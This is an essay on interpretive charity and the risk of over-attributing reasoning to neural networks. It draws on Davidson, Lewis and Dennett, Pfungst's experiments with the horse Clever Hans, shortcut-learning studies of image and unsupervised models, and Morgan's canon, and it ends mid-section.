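# Interpretive charity and the over-attribution of reasoning to neural networks

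## What is interpretive charity, and what does it mean to say that a network reasons?

Interpretive charity is the practice of interpreting a system so that its states and behaviour come out as mostly rational or correct. Philosophers developed the idea for interpreting people. A translator who meets an unknown language has to assume that its speakers are mostly right about what is in front of them, because otherwise translation cannot begin. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have a comparable task. They have to describe a network's numerical workings in words, and they often choose "reasoning", "planning" or the name of an algorithm. Critics suspect that such words would fit almost any network, even an untrained one, if the observer were looking for them.

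### Networks and the methods for explaining them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is made of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function (a common choice replaces negative sums with zero). The result is the unit's activation. Each layer's activations feed the next layer, until the last layer gives the output. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start out random, and a training algorithm compares the network's output on an example with the desired output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a vast number of examples.

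A language model is a neural network trained on text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, the network assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the string and runs the network again, repeating these steps to generate sentences.

Researchers can read every weight of a neural network, record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly, which no biologist can do with a brain, but they usually do not know how the network performs its task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this the strange paradox of the field and traces it to the fact that people grow networks rather than design them. Interpretability aims to close this gap. The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial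 Intelligence*, defines it as explaining what AI systems are doing in terms a human can understand.

An interpretability method takes some combination of a network's inputs, outputs, activations and weights and produces a statement, such as that certain pixels mattered most or that a group of units stands for cats. The researcher supplies the vocabulary of the statement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that this holds even for methods that search for patterns without labels, since the researcher has already assumed something about the form the patterns will take.

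### Four claims behind one phrase

Someone who hasn't memorized the capital of the state that contains Dallas can work it out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A language model can also answer "Austin". The working definition of reasoning in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) is arriving at a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that logically follow from each other. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model reasoned in this sense, since it might only have learned an association between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin". Someone who says that the model reasoned may be making any of four claims, which differ considerably in strength.

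The weakest claim is about information: an observer can read "Texas" from the activations. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. If the probe predicts the right state for most cities, the information is there. But it was likely to be there anyway, because the input contained "Dallas", and anyone who knows that Dallas is in Texas can infer the state from activations that still distinguish Dallas from other cities. The probe may itself be supplying the link between city and state, which it learned from its training examples. Chalmers reports the standing objection to probes, which is that correlations like this are easy to find.

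A claim about use goes further. It says that the information affects what the network does, which researchers can test by intervening on the network. Chalmers gives the example of a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Probes could recover from its activations which squares held black pieces and which held white. When the researchers altered the activations so that a probe would read white instead of black, the network made moves that suited the altered board. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, call a pattern of activations a representation only if it can also be wrong. For example, copying the "Texas" pattern into a run about Chicago should make the network treat Chicago as Texan. All this can hold even if the two-step story is false. The Texas information might only raise the probability of Texan place names in general,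 while a memorised link from Dallas to Austin selects Austin in particular.

Another claim is that Texas serves as an intermediate step, so that the network gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. If this is right, replacing the Texas pattern with the California pattern and leaving everything else alone should change the answer to Sacramento. Researchers have tried this experiment on language models.

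The strongest claim is that the steps form a procedure that works on new cases, such as towns the experimenters had not tried, other wordings, and perhaps an invented country whose provinces and capitals are given in the question. An intermediate state can affect the output without meeting this standard. Chalmers describes work by Meng and colleagues, who located activations in the middle of a language model that mattered for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers can then adjust that part of the network until the model produces "Rome", and the altered model will even generate advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. Yet it does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed something closer to a habit tied to particular wording than to a belief about where the tower is.

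In ordinary speech, "reasoning" implies at least one intermediate step, and people who want to rely on a system usually need it to follow a procedure as well. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whatever they call it. A system that fails on unfamiliar cases may still have used steps on familiar ones, just as people who reason well about American states can make mistakes about Swiss cantons. Evidence for a weaker claim is not evidence for a stronger one, and much of what looks like discovery in this field comes from testing whether a network contains or uses information and then calling the result "reasoning" in the paper's title.

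### The principle of charity

The term comes from the philosopher Neil Wilson, who in 1959 proposed a rule for deciding whom a speaker means by a name. Suppose Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, overused a certain Latin construction and was married to Boadicea. Wilson's rule is to pick the individual who makes the largest number of these statements true, so Charles means Julius Caesar, even though Caesar was not married to Boadicea.

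W.V. Quine applied the idea much more widely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* retells his thought experiment about a linguist who has to translate a language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker calls out "Gavagai!" The linguist considers what she would have said in his place and tries "Lo, a rabbit", assuming that he sees what she sees and speaks accordingly. Quine applied the same thought to logic, arguing that if a translation has the speakers affirming contradictions, the translation is more likely to be at fault than the speakers. He still thought that this left translation unsettled. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* summarizes his indeterminacy thesis as the claim that there are always alternative translations and that nothing objective decides which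 is right.

Donald Davidson argued that this rule of thumb is a requirement of interpretation. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) wrote that "charity is not an option, but a condition of having a workable theory". Which sentences a person holds true depends on both what the sentences mean and what the person believes. An interpreter starting from scratch can observe only which sentences the speaker holds true. She needs his beliefs to work out the meanings, but she needs the meanings to work out any but his crudest beliefs. She can start only by assuming that he mostly agrees with her, and then matching each sentence to the circumstances that, as far as she can tell, obtain when he holds it true. Davidson's example uses ketches and yawls, two kinds of sailing boat that differ in the position of the smaller mast. A ketch goes by and a friend says, "Look at that handsome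 yawl." He may have mistaken the boat, but if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, it is more plausible that he uses the word "yawl" differently. The listener therefore reinterprets the word instead of attributing a false belief to him.

Davidson still allows for errors that the interpreter can explain, but he argues that people need a background of agreement before they can say what they disagree about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two assumptions: coherence, that the speaker reasons more or less logically, and correspondence, that he believes what the interpreter would believe in his position. It treats coherence as a condition for interpretation rather than an empirical guess about how clever the speaker is, since there is nothing to interpret if the interpreter cannot find enough consistency in his behaviour.

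David Lewis made the constraints explicit. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charges of his particles, and asks how those facts fix what Karl believes, desires and means. He lists six principles:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way his body moves.
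- Truthfulness: his attitudes fit a convention of speaking truly in his language.
- Generativity: the meanings of his sentences follow from finite and preferably simple rules.
- Manifestation: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- The Triangle Principle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis thought a crude form of charity, which assumes that Karl shares our opinions, was too strong. The improved form requires a single method of learning from evidence that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. If Karl has met only misleading evidence, we should therefore attribute false beliefs to him.

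Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the subject of his 1987 book, makes charity a method of prediction. The observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do what such an agent would do. Most people play against a chess computer this way, since they can't use its physics or its program to predict its moves during a game. Dennett held, roughly, that a system is a believer if its behaviour can be richly and reliably predicted this way, and that no further inner fact is needed. Chalmers places the stance among broadly behaviourist programmes, which is a limitation when it is applied to networks, because a system that had memorised the answer about Dallas and one that had worked it out would get the same prediction.

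### Irrational people and the principle of humanity

The obvious objection to charity is that people are often irrational, in well-documented ways, and a rule that forbids interpreters to notice this would undermine much of social science. In *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, Henderson (1987) answers that charity is preparatory. Translators need it to build a provisional first translation, and once they have one, they can find that the speakers reason badly about particular matters.

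In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed a rival principle, the principle of humanity, which changes what the interpreter should maximise. The interpreter should assume that the other person's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to the world as the interpreter's own are, and attribute the attitudes that the interpreter would have had in those circumstances. Suppose a woman has learned her geography from a misprinted atlas that puts Dallas in Oklahoma, and answers the question about the capital with "Oklahoma City". An interpreter applying crude charity would look for a reading on which she is right. Under the principle of humanity, the interpreter would instead attribute to her a false belief about Dallas and a sound inference from it, which is surely the better account. Lewis's improved version of charity would lead to the same interpretation.

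Both replies seem right about people. But they let an interpreter count an answer as evidence of reasoning whether it is correct or an understandable mistake, and that extra room becomes important with machines. If Oklahoma City can be evidence of reasoning, it is fair to ask which answer could have been evidence against it. We can answer that question for the woman, because we can look at her atlas and ask her about Tulsa.

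### When a condition becomes a bias

Davidson's argument assumes that there is a speaker and concerns how to interpret him. Lewis allows that Karl might have no beliefs, desires or meanings at all, and his principles constrain only what these must be like if Karl has them. Lewis treats the claim that almost every human being has them as a separate empirical claim, so well confirmed that we take it for granted. The claim that a particular network takes intermediate steps has no comparable confirmation. Whether those steps exist is the question in dispute, and a successful charitable reading cannot settle it if the reading assumed that they do.

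The interpreter of a network also has a freedom that Davidson's interpreter lacks. A speaker's words already come in sentences, but a network's activations don't come divided into meaningful units. The researcher decides which layer to examine, how to combine the units in it, which values of the combination count as "Texas", which algorithm to compare the network with, and which inputs to include. The function that matches activations to the algorithm's variables is called the alignment map (unrelated to aligning AI with human values). If any function is allowed, charity no longer constrains the interpretation.

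Suppose a program contains only a list of a thousand American cities, each paired with its state's capital (Dallas, Austin; Houston, Austin; Fresno, Sacramento). The list doesn't include any U.S. states. An interpreter who can define the program's internal states however she likes can group all the rows that end in "Austin", call that group "Texas", and say that the program first finds the state and then finds the state's capital. Her description fits every answer the program gives because she defined the groups from the answers. She could do the same for any other program that gives the same answers, whatever happens inside it.

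Two tests would show that her reading is wrong. She cannot change "Texas" to "California" and leave the rest of the program alone, because the program has no separate "Texas" to change. And if someone tells the program that a newly founded town is in Texas, it cannot use that fact to reach the answer "Austin". Her reading therefore fails when tested on steps or new cases, though it would easily pass a test of whether it matches the program's behaviour. A null model, a comparison system known to lack the claimed mechanism, can also help expose a mistaken reading. If the method finds "Texas" there too, then finding it in the original network is little evidence that the network has the mechanism.

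Philosophers worried about the same freedom in interpreting people. Lewis admitted that different compromises among his six principles could give different interpretations of Karl. But he refused to accept that there could be two perfect solutions, and wrote that a proof of their existence would persuade him only that "we have not yet found all the constraints". This attitude is sensible for Karl, since we know a great deal about him beforehand. It is also useful for networks, provided people look for the missing constraint before they announce a result.

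Labels on a machine's internal states can in principle be justified. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) gives the example of a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state is the state of having 6099241494 in register 17. The state deserves that description because of the causal role it plays in calculators of that model generally, so the description still applies in a defective unit where the state no longer plays that role. Anyone can check the role across thousands of machines, which gives the label much more support than a label on one network's activations that has been tried on a few dozen prompts.

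### Charity in the study of networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" to the assumption that there is something sensible to find. In its strong form, the principle is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given time, good explanations and whatever tools they need. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". They contrast this with "alien concepts", which matter to the network's computation but which no explanation could convey to a person. They offer the principle as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true, and leave the definition of the relevant class to later work. They do argue that the project of explaining networks mechanistically cannot succeed unless the weak form is true.

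The case for explanatory optimism resembles Davidson's claim that charity is not optional. In both, a project needs an assumption, which is a reason to work under it but not to think it true. Explanatory optimism is a weaker assumption than charity, since it requires only that networks be intelligible, not that they be right. A network that answered the Dallas question from a memorised list would be entirely intelligible, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks have memorised their answers or rely on bags of faulty heuristics. Researchers slip from optimism into charity when they expect the explanation to be a textbook algorithm and stop looking once one fits.

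Their own safeguard is to distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's activations, layer by layer, over some stated range of inputs. The two-step story about Dallas is behaviourally faithful to any system that answers "Austin". For explanatory faithfulness, the intermediate value "Texas" must also match the network's activations in the right place. How strict this requirement is depends on what counts as a match, and therefore on the alignment map.

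Chalmers, whose approach is closer to Lewis's, wants researchers to explain AI systems by their propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or thinking it likely that something is the case. He wants this because researchers who know only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system can't tell whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and if they know only that it represents some outcome, they can't tell whether the outcome is a goal or a forecast. The long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. His sample log for a chess program has the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. An extension, "reason logging", would add links from earlier attitudes to later ones wherever the earlier ones played a substantial role in forming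 the later. For the Dallas question, a link from "Dallas is in Texas" to "the answer is Austin" would mean that the system took the intermediate step. Chalmers says that no broad and reliable technique for thought logging or reason logging exists yet.

Chalmers's proposal uses interpretive charity in two places. First, he expects AI systems to obey some version of the principle that an agent does what it believes will bring about what it wants, because the principle is plausibly part of what believing and wanting are. This principle is close to Lewis's Rationalization. If it holds by definition, no behaviour can count against it, since the interpreter can always adjust the attributed wants. Second, he avoids the dispute over machine minds by stipulating a weaker, "generalized" kind of attitude, which even a thermostat can have when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70.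 This is reasonable, but an attitude that a thermostat can have is no sign of reasoning, so a log full of such attitudes would not establish the interesting claims.

One attempt to take up the proposal shows how much can follow from a definition alone. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, treat every unit of a network as a reason for or against propositions such as "the image shows a 3". They take a sample of images and give each an initial probability. They then multiply the probability of each image by e raised to the power of the unit's activation on that image, and rescale so that the total is one. The strength with which the unit counts in favour of a proposition is half the logarithm of the ratio between the new odds and the old odds:

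strength = ½ · log(new odds ÷ old odds)

If four images are equally likely and two of them show a 3, a unit with activation 1 on the threes and 0 on the others raises the odds of a 3 from 1 to e, which gives it a strength of 0.5. A unit with arbitrary activations, say 0.3 and −0.1 on the threes and 0.2 and 0.4 on the others, has a strength of about −0.09, which makes it a weak reason against the image being a 3. The formula gives a value for every unit and every proposition whose initial probability is neither zero nor one, so even a network with random weights contains many "reasons" in this sense.

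Hornischer and Leitgeb support their case with interventions rather than relying on the scores. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy, they took the 20 units in one layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit and reset each to its average minus three times its current value. For every digit except 1, the network then gave a wrong answer every time. They note that steering the network to a chosen digit is harder, and this worked about 60 percent of the time for seven of the ten digits. These interventions are evidence that the network uses those units to classify digits. The word "reason" suggests more than that, but only because of the theory's vocabulary.

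### Grounds for expecting over-attribution

The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about this kind of vocabulary in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He criticized what he called wishful mnemonics, where programmers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then took the names for achievements. He wrote that a researcher who does this is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" (reprinted in Quanta Magazine). His remedy was to call the program's main loop "G0034" and see whether anyone could still be persuaded that it implemented some part of understanding. A reader can apply the same test to a paper on neural networks by replacing "the Texas feature" with "direction 4,117 in layer 12" and asking which sentences remain convincing. McDermott added that he expected people in other fields to have equally bad faults.

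The programmers of 1976 knew what their loops did because they had written them, but with a trained network, a reader often has only the name to go on. People also readily attribute minds to things. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box with a flap, and nearly all of them described living beings who chased, bullied and hid from one another. The shapes prompted this without using any language, whereas language models produce fluent first-person English. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people respond to language "in a way that is very anthropomorphizing".

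An observer who is prone to see agents will see them whether or not they are there, so the observer's conviction that a network reasons carries little weight. A description of a network in mental terms may still be true, but it needs support from something other than how well it reads.

### Two errors

Over-attribution means crediting a system with a richer process, such as reasoning, than the evidence supports. Under-attribution means denying that a system has a capacity or process that it does have. Only under-attribution requires the claim to be false, so a researcher who announces a two-step process based on a probe has over-attributed even if the network later turns out to work in two steps.

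Over-attribution can lead people to rely on a network when they shouldn't. Someone who believes that a network finds the state and then the capital will expect it to handle unfamiliar towns, and will be surprised when it doesn't. Someone who monitors the supposed "Texas" state to catch errors early may be monitoring an internal state that has no effect on the answer. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that a right answer is grounds for trust only when the system reached it for the right reason.

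Under-attribution can leave people unprepared just as easily. In 2025 a team at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models, language models trained to write out long chains of steps before they answer, collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Many readers took this to mean that the whole approach was flawed. In May 2026 one of OpenAI's models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in a single attempt. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who has a stake in the matter, told Quanta Magazine that the Apple result reflected a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. We can't tell from the proof what process produced it, so it does not establish that the model reasons in the sense of taking steps that follow from one another. But anyone who had made plans on the assumption that the collapse would persist would have been unprepared for a model that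 could solve this problem.

Morgan's canon, a rule in comparative psychology, favours explanations of an animal's behaviour that require less sophisticated mental abilities. A similar rule for neural networks would favour denying that they reason. It would reduce the risk of attributing reasoning to a network that lacks it, but increase the risk of overlooking reasoning in a network that has it. Anyone who adopts the rule therefore needs to argue that the second mistake is less serious.

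## What did Clever Hans show, and do neural networks do the same?

The best-known case of over-attribution is Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic. Mr von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was showing him to visitors in Berlin in 1904. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained how the horse got his answers. Machine-learning researchers have since borrowed the name for systems that give right answers by relying on something other than what the task's designers intended.

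### The horse and the commission

Von Osten had spent about four years teaching Hans with wooden pins, a counting frame and carrots. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot. He tapped nine times and then ten when asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2. He gave the factors of 28, named the notes in a chord, and spelled words using a table that turned letters into pairs of numbers. Educators who saw Hans put him at the level of a 13- or 14-year-old child.

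Many people suspected fraud, but von Osten charged no admission, and other people could get correct answers when he was away, including Schillings, a zoologist who had arrived as a sceptic. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to find out whether anyone was using tricks. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and another his right hand. They also had him crouch behind a different questioner, out of the horse's sight, and Hans still made very few errors. The commission reported that it had found no tricks and no unintentional signs of any familiar kind, and it recommended further study. Many people took this to mean that the horse could think, although the commission had not said so.

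Hiding von Osten proved little when the questioner was in plain view and knew the answer. The commission came closer to the right test in five trials. Schillings gave Hans a number and left, then von Osten, who had not heard the number, asked Hans to do a calculation with it. Hans nearly always tapped the original number. A misunderstanding may have contributed to this, since according to the commission's records, Schillings had told Hans in the first two trials to repeat the number.

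Von Osten interpreted Hans's answers even more charitably, so that none could count against the horse. When Hans insisted that two times two was five, von Osten attributed this to stubbornness. When Hans failed with a questioner who did not know the answer, von Osten's explanation was that the horse had noticed the man's ignorance and lost respect for him.

### Pfungst's experiments

Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, tested Hans on the same kinds of problem with and without a questioner who knew the answer. When shown cards with numbers on them, Hans was right in 98 percent of the 42 trials where the questioner knew the number, but in only 8 percent of the 49 trials where nobody present had seen the card. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so only Hans heard both. He got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated the problems knowing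 the totals.

Pfungst fitted Hans with blinders to find out how the answer reached him. Hans was right in 89 percent of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6 percent of those in which he certainly could not. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, Hans strained to see round them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He was right in 72 percent of those trials. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it look as though Hans did not need to see anyone.

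Pfungst eventually found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner relaxed and his head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. None of the questioners knew they were doing this, and Pfungst noticed his own movements only after he had seen von Osten's.

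Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. If he stood upright, Hans did nothing, whatever the question. If he lowered his head a little, Hans began tapping in 29 of 30 trials. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. Pfungst also found that a questioner could turn his back and still get an answer, although *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of similar behaviour in machine learning, says that Hans relied on facial expressions. Raised eyebrows and flared nostrils did seem to stop the horse, but Pfungst could not rule out that the head moved with them.

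In the laboratory, Pfungst played the part of the horse. Twenty-five people who did not know the purpose stood beside him and thought of a number. He tapped with his hand until he saw a signal to stop. All but two made the same kind of head movement, usually of a millimetre or less. He estimated that von Osten's had been at most a fifth of a millimetre. In another test, twelve people thought of words such as "up", "left" or "no", and he guessed correctly in 73 percent of 350 trials.

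### Why closer observation did not settle it

The observers were honest, and the horse did give the right answers. He might have been calculating, or he might have been following a signal that usually accompanies the right answer. Both explanations predict that he would be right when the questioner knew the answer, so even a thousand more successes of that kind would not have shown which was correct. The explanations predict different results only when the questioner doesn't know the answer.

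Even careful measurement of the ordinary performance was ambiguous. Pfungst had observers time the questioner's head movement and the horse's reaction with separate stopwatches. When Schillings or Pfungst asked the questions, the head usually moved first. With von Osten the results were messy, and in one series the horse's reaction was recorded first in all eight trials. Pfungst blamed lack of practice, which is plausible because later series came out better. But the deliberate movements were much stronger evidence, because they made the horse tap when there was no problem to solve.

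Von Osten could also have discovered his mistake by asking Hans about something he hadn't taught him. He never moved on to a harder kind of problem until he was sure that Hans had mastered the easier one. Pfungst remarks that if von Osten had skipped ahead to the logarithm of 1000, he would have found that new material gave the horse no difficulty. Success on untaught problems is usually good evidence of ability, but here it would have been evidence that Hans was responding to a cue.

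### Image classifiers

The machine example usually compared to Hans also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two programs for recognising objects in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural design that summarises small patches of an image statistically. They performed almost equally well on horses, with average precision (a score that rewards ranking the horse pictures above the rest) of 81.6 percent for the network and 80.5 percent for the older program.

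The researchers then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a program's output score and divides it among the inputs to each layer in turn, until every pixel has a share. This produces a saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of an input said to matter most for the output. The network's map marked the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map often marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag from the same online source. People had used the collection as a benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

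Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the tag the way Pfungst had tested the head movement. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the older program no longer detected a horse, while the network's classification stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older program detected a horse.

So the model famous for cheating was not a neural network. The neural network passed this test but failed another. It accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane pictures the padding was usually plain blue sky, and the network had come to rely on it. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output. The researchers missed this when they inspected the saliency maps by eye, and found it only when they used a computer to sort the maps into clusters.

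### Models trained without labels

An unsupervised model learns from data that nobody has labelled for the task. Developers then build many classifiers on top of it, all of which can inherit a bad cue. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such cues in several models, including PubMedCLIP, which was trained to match medical images with their captions. A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP reached 88.6 percent accuracy on chest X-rays from two merged collections, but on the more varied collection it wrongly flagged 40 percent of the patients without COVID-19. Using an extension of relevance propagation to pairs of images, the researchers traced the similarity between COVID-positive X-rays to text-like annotations on both images.

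CLIP, the general-purpose model behind PubMedCLIP, showed a similar dependence on text. A classifier built on it sorted photographs into eight kinds of truck with 85.0 percent accuracy, partly by using logos. When the researchers pasted a logo onto every image, so that logos no longer distinguished the kinds of truck, accuracy fell to 80.5 percent. The accuracy of two other unsupervised models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, hardly changed. The researchers blame the training method more than the data, because CLIP learns by matching pictures with captions, and text in a picture helps with that.

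They also tested a simple detector of factory defects, again not a neural network, which compares each new photograph with photographs of good products. It missed 4 percent of defects at first, and 26 percent after a switch to better software for shrinking the photographs. The better software smoothed away pixel-level noise that the detector had been relying on.

### When the explanation follows a cue

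Saliency maps were useful in these cases, since nobody would have thought to erase the copyright tag without them. But a researcher looking for cues can be misled in the same way as the commission was. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their network's success with horses varied with the presence of a hurdle, but the saliency maps marked the jumping horse and its rider. Photographs with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-leap, so comparing pictures with and without hurdles may measure the effect of the pose rather than of the hurdle. Similarly, an internal feature that a researcher labels "reasoning" may only respond to words such as "wait".

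Maps can also mislead. Kauffmann and colleagues report that on photographs of fish, the unsupervised models focused on people in the picture and were unresponsive to the fish. When they kept only pictures that contained people and rebalanced the classes, the accuracy of the classifier built on Barlow Twins fell from 83.1 to 75.6 percent. Guessing among the sixteen kinds of fish would give about 6 percent, so the classifier must have used something besides the presence of a person to tell them apart. It might have used the scenery, but "unresponsive to the fish" is a stronger conclusion than the maps can support.

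### Reasoning models

In tests of reasoning, the way the questions are built can provide the cue. Quanta Magazine reports a study by Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models did very well on a carefully designed set of analogy-like visual puzzles using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Suppose a puzzle shows several pictures before and after a change, and the intended rule is to delete the topmost shape. If the topmost shape is also red in every picture, "delete the red shape" works equally well, and both rules earn the same score. Adding a picture with a blue shape on top would distinguish them, because only the intended rule would delete that shape.

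The same models, or close relatives, have also won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 mathematical problems. Unsolved research problems have an advantage over benchmarks because there is no solution to leak. When OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem, it was therefore what Pfungst called a trial without knowledge. This rules out the explanation for Hans's success, that he picked up cues from people who knew the answer, but not every alternative to reasoning.

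Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies AI planning at Arizona State University, proposes one such alternative. He told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models probably perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, the models stitch together pieces that resemble the worked solutions in their training data. He calls this a working hypothesis. It is harder to test than the explanation of Hans because it includes no specific cue that an experimenter could remove. If stitching can produce a new proof of a famous problem, defenders of the hypothesis also need to say what stitching could not produce.

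Some successes are partly due to other software. Kambhampati and Mitchell point out that conventional programs often guide a model and check its output, as the proof checker Lean does in one of Google DeepMind's systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the unit distance proof did not depend on such help. Every researcher the magazine interviewed also accepted that failures found in smaller, open models may not occur in the newest ones.

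### Using a cue and being unable to do without it

People often use "Clever Hans" for two different findings, that a system uses a cue and that it can't do the task without that cue. The table compares scores when a cue was informative with scores after the experimenters removed it or made it useless.

| System and task | Cue informative | Cue removed or useless |
|---|---|---|
| Hans, number cards (Pfungst) | 98% | 8% |
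| Hans, large blinders (Pfungst) | 89% | 6% |
| CLIP, trucks (Kauffmann and colleagues) | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR, fish (Kauffmann and colleagues) | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins, fish (Kauffmann and colleagues) | 83.1% | 75.6% |

Hans could answer almost nothing correctly without the cue. CLIP's accuracy fell by less than five percentage points, and the model could already tell trucks apart without the cue. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text, accuracy was 85.2 percent on the original trucks and 85.0 percent on those with the added logo.

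The horse classifier falls somewhere in between. Four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, and the program would have scored far lower if it had recognised only the tagged ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that it also used hurdles and, in one cluster of pictures, the horse and rider, yet they write that it obviously does not truly understand the concept of a horse. They showed that the tag could override everything else in a picture, which is a serious fault in a classifier, but they did not show that the program relied on the tag alone.

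Even a fall to chance is limited evidence, because a system that has always had an easy cue may never have needed to learn the task. Hans got carrots for stopping when a head moved, and counting would have earned him nothing extra. Yet in his report of December 1904, Stumpf took four years of patient, fruitless teaching as support for the old view that animals, at least up to the hoofed mammals, are incapable of conceptual thought. Pfungst was more careful. He was sure that Hans could not count and doubted that better teaching would have made a horse think, but he warned against generalising from an animal that people had kept isolated and confined. He added that nobody had yet suggested a suitable method for detecting any conceptual thought in animals.

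## Should the less demanding explanation of behaviour be preferred?

Psychologists who study animals have an old rule, Morgan's canon, for cases like that of Hans, where two explanations fit the same behaviour. C. Lloyd Morgan wrote in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894) that we may not explain an action by "a higher psychical faculty" if we can explain it by one "which stands lower in the psychological scale". Morgan's dog opened a gate by lifting the latch with its head. It had first lifted the latch by accident, and it learned to repeat the movement that had let it out. Since trial and error can explain the trick, under the canon we may not credit the dog with understanding latches, even though it seemed to understand them.

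In the second edition (1903), Morgan added the qualification that a researcher may explain a particular action by a higher process if there is already "independent evidence" that the animal has that process. If the dog had opened several unfamiliar kinds of latch at the first attempt, Morgan could have accepted that it understood the one on the gate.

### Higher, lower and simpler

On Morgan's evolutionary scale, higher processes were those that had developed later, out of lower ones. He put reason, or "intellectual thought", above "mere intelligence", by which he meant learning from practical experience. He conceded that the word "faculty" was perhaps unfortunate, because it suggested separate compartments of the mind, and offered a second version of the canon that refers to processes instead.

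Many scientists treat the canon as a case of parsimony, the general preference for simple explanations, but Morgan didn't. He accepted that it often seems simpler to explain an animal's behaviour by reasoning, and replied that simplicity is "no necessary criterion" of truth. A sudden crack in the earth would be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than a river wearing away the rock for ages, but geologists accept that the river formed it. Morgan added that explaining the behaviour by reasoning assumes a complicated mind. Thomas (1998) suggests in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* that no statement in the history of comparative psychology has been misrepresented more. Parsimony is still the dominant reading, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which cites a 2025 survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists.

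The two rules can favour opposite explanations. If the dog learned to open the gate by trial and error, a lucky accident must have happened at some point in its past. Morgan could vouch for that accident, but someone who met the dog later could not. She would need fewer assumptions about the dog's history if she supposed that it understood latches.

### Morgan's argument from evolution

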